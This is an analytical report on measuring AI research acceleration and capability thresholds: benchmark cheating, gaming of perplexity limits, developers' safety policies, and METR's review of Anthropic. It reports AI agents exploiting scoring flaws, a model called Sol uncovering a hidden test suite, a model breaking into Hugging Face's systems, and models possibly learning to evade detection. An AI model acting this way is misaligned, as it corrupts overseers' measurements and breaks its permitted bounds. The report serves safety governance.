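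Applying the same discount for cheating to every model's score wouldn't solve the problem, because models cheat at very different rates. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which measured how often AI agents exploit weaknesses in scoring across 25 test scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to METR, prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also change how often a model cheats, so testers may change the measured rate unintentionally. METR also says that it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

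### Pretraining perplexity as a shared limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use a different kind of indicator, one that doesn't depend on test tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve its problem-solving. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking how well the model predicts unseen text after the pretraining stage. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

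$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Perplexity is *e* raised to this loss, and lower values mean better prediction. On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the right token rose from 37 percent at a loss of 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

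Pretraining loss has remained useful since the earliest GPT models, whereas benchmarks need replacing once models score near the maximum. It can also show a change in the pace of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

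However, the loss has an unusual weakness as a trigger, because a company would want a worse score and could easily get one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be very capable while giving the letter Z no probability, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but much smaller changes would be enough. If a model gave the right token 1/55 of its former probability at one position in a hundred, its loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 55 = 0.04. That would raise a loss of 0.76 to 0.80 and hide about three months of improvement at the 2026 rate of progress.

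Changing the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, also changes the reading. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. Suppose the logarithms for a passage of 1,000 characters add up to 200. With tokens of 3.5 characters the loss is 0.70, and with tokens of 4 characters it is 0.80, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.20 both times. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all companies. They are less sure that auditors could define gaming, because a company might have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or training objective.

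OpenAI acknowledges that no one knows the lowest possible loss, and that smaller improvements will matter more as models approach it. Gaming therefore becomes more serious over time, because the same 0.04 difference in loss would hide a larger gain in ability.

### Effort moves to what the limit leaves out

A company can also obey the limit and become more capable in ways that the indicator doesn't register. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), these are that it misses progress from reinforcement learning, that a company can make the figure worse at almost no cost, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement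 learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from the AECI, Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. These scores come from an OpenAI rival's internal index, but OpenAI itself lists as a weakness that its measure doesn't count progress outside pretraining.

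Economists have a theory of this kind of shift. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for a measured task draws effort away from the others whenever work on one makes work on another more costly. In a simple version with quadratic costs, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the payoffs per unit of effort and γ is how strongly the tasks compete, a worker chooses

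$$t_1=\frac{a_1-\gamma a_2}{1-\gamma^2},\qquad t_2=\frac{a_2-\gamma a_1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

A limit on perplexity lowers a company's payoff from pretraining, like a pay cut for one task. Let *t*₁ be effort on pretraining and *t*₂ effort on reinforcement learning, with γ = 0.5 and both payoffs equal to 1. The company puts 0.67 units into each. If the limit halves the payoff from pretraining, the company stops pretraining and raises its effort on reinforcement learning to 1.0. Total effort falls, so the limit slows the company, but by less than one would infer from pretraining alone.

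The substitution could also create new dangers. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to give a model aims its developers didn't intend. It also reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think companies could plausibly build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models through later training alone. They still favor the limit as a start because it would slow progress and companies could amend it as gaming became apparent.

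The direction of the incentive determines how to combine the loss with other measures. Alongside the loss, Kaplan wants to track general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. With illustrative thresholds of 0.88 for the loss and 145 for AECI, a rule that requires crossing either threshold fires for both GPT-4.5 and o3, while a rule that requires crossing both fires for neither, because each model crosses only one. A company can escape the stricter rule by shifting its effort to whichever kind of training lets it avoid crossing one of the thresholds.

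### How well the defenses work

Outside measurement stops the company from scoring its own model and choosing which runs to report. It works less well against anything the company does before handing over the model. Its value also depends on the terms of access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. Auditors of a perplexity limit would need deeper access. Larsen and colleagues say they would need to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI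 Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require independent testing and to place outside assessors inside companies with the same access as employees.

Undisclosed tests protect mainly against inflated scores, since a company can't train on questions it has never seen. They do little against a company that wants to score badly, because it can weaken the model it submits without knowing the questions. They also don't necessarily stop a model from attacking the scorer, as Sol did when it found ways to reveal a hidden test suite. Secrecy also makes broken tasks harder to find, because fewer people can check a private test. Engineers found the broken tasks in the public coding benchmarks by reading them.

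An indicator can be harder to fake in one direction than in the other. A company can easily make a model look weaker by raising its pretraining loss, but it loses customers if its products do worse on the tests that buyers follow. Scores that the company advertises are therefore hard to suppress, though easy to inflate, so they suit an any-of rule for a company that is reluctant to shift its research toward safety. This doesn't hold for a model that the company keeps for its own research, because low scores there lose it no customers. An uplift study is hard to fake in either direction if outsiders recruit the participants and grade the work, but it is slow.

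Rules fixed in advance prevent people from choosing the method that gives the answer they want. METR already counted cheating as failure before it tested Sol, so nobody could suspect it of choosing the 11.3-hour figure over the other two to suit OpenAI. A developer should also settle the test set, the tokenizer, the token budget, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating before it sees a result. But if the threshold is published, the developer knows exactly how far it has to lower a reading.

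A graded signal gives companies less reason to game an indicator. Suppose the safety share jumps from 5 to 25 percent of compute when an index reaches 150. A company that lowers a reading of 150 by one point keeps an extra 20 percent of its compute for other uses. If the share instead rises by one percentage point for each index point between 140 and 160, the same reduction frees only 1 percent. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory, in which weaker rewards for a measured result cause less distortion elsewhere.

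Penalties for tampering are harder to get right. Reactor operators count a channel that is out of service as a vote to shut down, and a developer could likewise count an indicator as a vote to shift when auditors find that someone has suppressed it. Under the two-of-three rule, a company with a dangerous model faces a 78.8 percent chance of a shift if it is honest. If it suppresses indicator B, the chance is 42 percent when the auditors miss the tampering and 88 percent when they catch it, so tampering lowers the overall chance of a shift unless they catch it at least 80 percent of the time. Making the shift automatic whenever auditors find tampering lowers that threshold to 63 percent. A company with a safe model is much easier to deter, since even under the milder penalty, tampering raises its chance of a shift once the auditors catch 10 percent of it.

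## How developers' written policies combine evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how they will respond as their models become dangerous, and all three policies have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. You can write each threshold as a combination of rules that require either any or all of a set of conditions. But the companies mostly don't say which measurements count or how strong the evidence must be, so their staff decide case by case.

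### Anthropic: doubled progress with a plausible cause

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, models can reach the automated-research threshold in two ways. They could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve, and it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. In logical notation:

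$$\text{threshold met} = R \;\vee\; \big[(O \vee X) \wedge A\big]$$

*R* stands for full replacement, *O* for an observed doubling, *X* for an expected doubling and *A* for plausible attribution to AI. The rule is met if *R* holds, or if *A* holds together with either *O* or *X*.

Doubling means as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would give in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, a ninefold gain, so a doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

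Anthropic has clarified this wording twice. In April 2026 it specified that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. The distinction matters because Kwa estimates that researchers' output had risen by a factor of 2.8 but overall progress by only 1.8. In July it ruled out cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if a chip shortage cut the underlying pace to 0.6 of the baseline and AI multiplied it by 2.5, the overall pace would be 1.5 times the baseline. The threshold wouldn't be met, even though AI had more than doubled the pace. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is more likely to stay steady. But if the shortage ended, progress would jump to 2.5 times the baseline without any new advance in AI, so a developer should track AI's contribution as well as the overall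 rate.

The policy gives no probability for "expect" or "plausible". Suppose staff see a 60 percent chance that progress has doubled or soon will, and a 70 percent chance that, if so, AI is a substantial cause. Each condition is more likely than not, but the probability that both hold is only 42 percent. A developer that requires the whole claim to be more likely than not would conclude that the threshold hasn't been met. A developer that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would act once the probability reached 10 percent.

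Outside reviewers can therefore read the rule differently from the company. METR did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which judged that models from July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The word "expect" later proved decisive when Anthropic declared in its November filing that the threshold was met, based on the models it expected, not those it had observed (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

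### OpenAI: a leading or a lagging indicator

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level. A model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI research scientist better than any human. The lagging indicator is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

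The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold would be triggered too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first. That much progress would take about seven months at five times the old pace. OpenAI doesn't specify how long "several months" is, and three months at that pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress. The essay contrasts this with Anthropic's threshold of twice the old rate. If both thresholds used the same baseline and the pace of progress doubled every year, it would go from twice to five times the old rate in about 16 months.

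Because either indicator is enough to satisfy the rule, a late lagging indicator does no harm if the leading one works. But OpenAI doesn't define a test for a superhuman research scientist, and the essay points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. If nobody can tell when the leading indicator has been met, the rule effectively depends on the lagging one alone.

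The essay proposes that development halt when an independent body judges that METR's measure of task length has reached two months. This rule would be clear, but two months is about 330 hours of work, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure much beyond 16 hours. If task length doubled every four months, models would have to improve for nearly a year and a half past that limit to reach the threshold. METR's estimate for one model also went from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it treated cheating, and an independent evaluator would still have to choose how to treat it.

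OpenAI's staff used judgment to make its first Critical designation, which was for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its model Astra. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI then ran more evaluations and announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold.

A developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" danger needs much weaker evidence than one that waits until danger "has been shown". With the three indicators used earlier and a prior of 20 percent, a single crossing leaves the probability of danger between 10 and 23 percent, which is too high to rule danger out but too low to establish it. The first developer is therefore using something close to an any-of rule, while the second needs at least two crossings before it acts.

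Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and no new version seems to have appeared by the start of December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared limits for all developers, based on perplexity and other evaluations. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that a company would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before crossing each limit, and that the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal would set numerical limits where the 2025 framework uses a description. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from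 its internal code, and that the proposal doesn't settle how the limits would be enforced.

### Google DeepMind: an alert followed by a review

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines two levels for AI research. At one, AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. At the other, AI can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

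The company runs "early warning evaluations" for both levels, each with an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach the level before the next round of testing. After an alert, staff assess how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. The framework doesn't give numbers for the alert thresholds or a formula for combining several tests.

The size of the margin depends on how often the company tests. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months and the company tests every six, that length can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between rounds. The alert threshold should then be about 35 percent of the dangerous length, or lower if the test understates what the model can do.

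An alert followed by a review is an all-of rule in two steps. If the alert catches 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 percent of safe ones, and an independent review catches 85 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent, together they catch 81 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 3 percent of safe ones. The procedure works well when the alert is very sensitive. If a poor test set-up means that only half of dangerous models trigger an alert, the procedure catches at most half, however good the reviewers are, unless they can start a review without an alert.

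### What follows when a threshold is met

| | Numbers in the research-automation threshold | Who decides | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate of progress, or full replacement within five times the cost | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, red-teaming, and risk reports with outside review |
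| OpenAI | One-fifth of the 2024 time, for "several months" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | None | Internal councils | A response plan, which may put development or release on hold |

None of these policies requires moving a stated share of research labor to safety when a combined signal is triggered, and no other developer appears to have published such a rule. Anthropic comes closest by making its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that the policy has "sufficient resources". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had also not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need.

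Anthropic began much of its planned response before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched its ambitious security projects. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed its red-teaming goal on October 6, about a month before the declaration. Starting work on a schedule avoids depending on a signal that may be late, but it also means that crossing the threshold adds less new safety work than the policy might suggest.

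The closest any developer has come to actually shifting research toward safety was in September 2026, when OpenAI, without using a formula, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already cited the preliminary evidence about Astra as a reason for urgency, along with an incident in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents aren't among the indicators in OpenAI's self-improvement threshold, but this one seems to have affected the company's behavior at least as much as a test score did.

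Some responses also depend on rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model mainly if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, or strong evidence that all competitors close to having one have strong safety measures. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

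A condition about rivals works like another indicator in an all-of rule. If the signal catches 79 percent of dangerous models and there is a 30 percent chance that either situation holds, the rule requires a delay for only 24 percent of dangerous models. A rule that shifts labor toward safety without delaying models would need such a condition less, since a company can fund safety research whatever its rivals do.

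### What outside reviewers found

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score only 54 percent overall and 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds.

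In Stelling and colleagues' scheme, a developer needs more than a measure of capability. It first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs each indicator of risk with an indicator of how well its safeguards work. When a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the paired safeguard indicator must meet a threshold too, and if the developer can't achieve that, it should pause. Stelling and colleagues also want safety margins, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" with no measurable meaning.

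This matters for a safety-shift signal because a developer can't work out how sensitive a rule should be until it has decided how much risk is acceptable. The scores measure only what companies wrote, not what they did, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The criteria also reward specific commitments, so a policy that relied on good expert judgment would score badly even if it worked.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, including choosing criteria, estimating likelihood and severity, and deciding what risk to accept. It separates problems where experts lack a consensus from those where a consensus exists but companies haven't applied it. The lack of a formula for combining indicators involves both kinds of problem. Nobody knows the right error rates, but companies could already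 state who decides, what happens when a result is missing, and how probable the danger must be before they act.

### Expert judgment or a rule fixed in advance

Anthropic first used fixed requirements. Its 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months, a stated amount of compute for drawing out a model's abilities, and a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. A year later, the company reported that the schedule had led teams to test often at the expense of developing better tests. It had also replaced one set of tasks named in the policy with tasks it considered better, and some evaluations hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it dropped these requirements and instead had staff make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It reasoned that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and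 that the best tests change often.

Later events support this. A rule tied to a coding benchmark with broken tasks could have become impossible to trigger, whereas people who learned about the flaw could discount the score. People using judgment can also consider evidence that nobody listed beforehand, such as the Hugging Face incident.

But these are mostly reasons to let experts change the tests. They don't show that experts should decide how much each test counts after seeing the results. Dawes found that people were good at choosing what to measure but poor at combining the measurements. None of those studies involved AI developers, but the policies contain no evidence that AI developers are an exception. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

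The argument for a fixed rule is that a company loses money and time when it responds to an alarm, so its leaders have a reason to dismiss it. No clear public case shows a developer dismissing a correct alarm, so this argument rests more on incentives than on evidence. Suppose a developer uses the two-of-three rule, the prior is 20 percent, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. If leaders dismiss 80 percent of false alarms and 40 percent of true ones, the average loss rises from 0.15 to 0.32 of the loss from a needless shift. Dismissing alarms would reduce the average loss only if leaders were at least 23 times as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a true one.

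Under the same assumptions, letting experts add an alarm helps if they are about six times as likely to raise one for a dangerous model that the rule missed as for a safe model that the rule correctly passed. This favors letting experts trigger an alarm but not cancel one, as with the manual shutdown in a reactor. But the result depends on the prior probability that a model is dangerous. If it is 5 percent, dismissing alarms helps when leaders are 5 times as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a true one, while adding alarms helps only if experts are 29 times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one. When danger is unlikely, the better protection may be to let an outside body cancel alarms, since it doesn't share the company's reasons for canceling them.

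A fixed rule also offers little protection if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate and also propose changes to the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, but a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. The April and July clarifications both made the threshold harder to meet than it was under the broadest reading of the earlier text. But Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the July clarification, which is evidence against the suspicion that it was trying to avoid an alarm. A notice period would address the problem, for example by applying changes only to models the company hadn't yet begun to test.

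Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This may discourage developers from making precise commitments, because it is easy to tell whether a company has broken a promise to move 20 percent of its researchers within a month, but hard to tell whether it has broken a promise to respond "as appropriate." Regulators who want precise commitments may therefore have to require them.

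External review gives some protection when a decision rests on judgment. Anthropic's reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and can publish their disagreement, but they can't overrule the company. The policy requires full external review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and has significantly redacted the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, and METR reviewed the August 2026 report before Anthropic declared the threshold met. But reviewers most need to catch a wrong conclusion that a model is below the threshold, and the policy doesn't automatically require a review when Anthropic reaches that conclusion.

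Developers can also require evidence that it is safe to continue, instead of waiting for evidence of danger before they respond. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Anthropic took a smaller step in this direction by promising a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. If work can't continue without such evidence, a late or inconclusive study delays capability work instead of the safety response. Somebody still has to judge whether the documentation is good enough, and OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases.

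## Anthropic in 2026: many indicators and one threshold

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer that had to turn many indicators into one decision. Its research-automation threshold requires, roughly, that its models improve twice as fast as before and that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. During 2026 the company had staff surveys, counts of code, benchmark trends and ratings of how much work its models led. Some of these had passed the twofold mark by March, while others were still slightly short of it in October. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10.

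### A staff survey and a code count

In February, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models, arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models.

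In May, METR criticized the survey for having too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and poor framing. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey was little evidence either way and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested this and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It asked Anthropic for better surveys and for other indicators that would give earlier warning.

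The next readings were much higher. In the March poll, the median employee reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical employees instead worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

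Anthropic reported another high reading in June, an eightfold rise in merged code, which Kwa used to estimate researchers' output. Anthropic called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The threshold concerns how fast the models improve, which neither figure measures.

### One answer in public and a less certain one in private

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the updated threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The company also lowered its confidence in that judgment because models were scoring near the maximum on its most concrete tests. Those tests were therefore becoming less informative as the models approached the threshold.

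METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the report's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

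A yes/no rule with a threshold of two records 1.97 as "no". If the reading has a random error of 10 percent and the developer has no other information, there is a 44 percent chance that the true value is two or more. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

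In September, Anthropic published a different kind of indicator in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Under human supervision, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, so it may share errors with other results they graded.

Even an accurate 26 percent wouldn't show that research had doubled in speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any further gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent, and the index doesn't measure that help.

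Two system cards (the documents Anthropic publishes with new models) also gave estimates. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, from late September, gave "at least" 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The Haiku 5.5 card gave about 1.7 times. Neither showed a doubling, although "at least 1.5" doesn't rule one out.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

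METR's investigation was the first attempt by outsiders to combine all this evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and that they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

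METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it. According to thezvi, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, years of data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code counts and spending on AI agents. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

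Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from the Haiku card's 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. From released models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. An outside body that tests only released models would therefore detect an acceleration months late.

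METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Since October 2025, scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, most of the assessment team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Some members of the team disagreed.

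### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but that growth hadn't sped up. Infobae reports METR's estimate that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI, and METR stresses how uncertain this is. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure.

The public evidence for 80 percent is fairly thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the argument from timing. A better argument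 is that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could start an acceleration but would not easily explain why it has lasted a year. METR's other reasons are redacted.

The 80 percent matters because "twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast as without AI" are different claims. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 80 percent of that, or 0.72, so the rate without AI would be 1.18. AI makes progress 1.9/1.18 = 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's public statement in August was about the comparison with progress without AI, which may explain part of its disagreement with METR.

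Anthropic's policy requires the rate of progress to double on both comparisons. If the other causes would have operated anyway, METR's central figures show that the rate roughly doubled compared with the past, but not compared with what it would have been without AI. With the same 80 percent split, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to pass both. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares the new rate only with the fastest earlier one and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

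### How firm the 1.9 is

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the form of the analysis. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. But Rodriguez says that almost every version METR tried came out around twice as fast, so the extremes may be unusual.

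Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a doubling in the pace of progress from an acceleration of 1.3 times, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Using the published interval alone, a reading of 1.9 is about 16 times as probable under a doubling as under the smaller acceleration, which would raise a 20 percent prior probability of a doubling to 80 percent. If the developer also includes the error implied by treating 1.1 to 2.9 as plus or minus two standard deviations, the ratio falls to about 2.3 and the probability rises only to 37 percent. The lower figure is probably too cautious if most of the alternatives cluster near two, but a developer that relied on the published interval would be far too confident.

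The estimate was also lower, at 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow start, or rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. A slow start would inflate the ratio considerably. If Anthropic's earlier rate had been 20 percent higher, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.6.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a different argument to conclude that the underlying trend is only 1.4 times as steep. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and he allows for the one-off jump that larger runs usually bring. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised a similar possibility about Mythos Preview. It also raised the concern that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on them relative to independent tests.

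One of the two main replies to Ord is METR's finding that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. The other comes from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the benchmark trend was just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but readers can't check that claim. They can partly check the trend using public scores, as the economist Karthik Tadepalli did. He expected to find a flaw but ended up convinced.

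The index could also be too low, because models are reaching the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes later gains look smaller. METR notes that mathematics scores haven't risen much faster, even though models have begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The index could also be too high, because the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer research work may be slower.

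### Why a poll of 12 times counts for little

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR estimated. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji, and on average they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR gave these polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers, and because individual employees can speed up more than the company does. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

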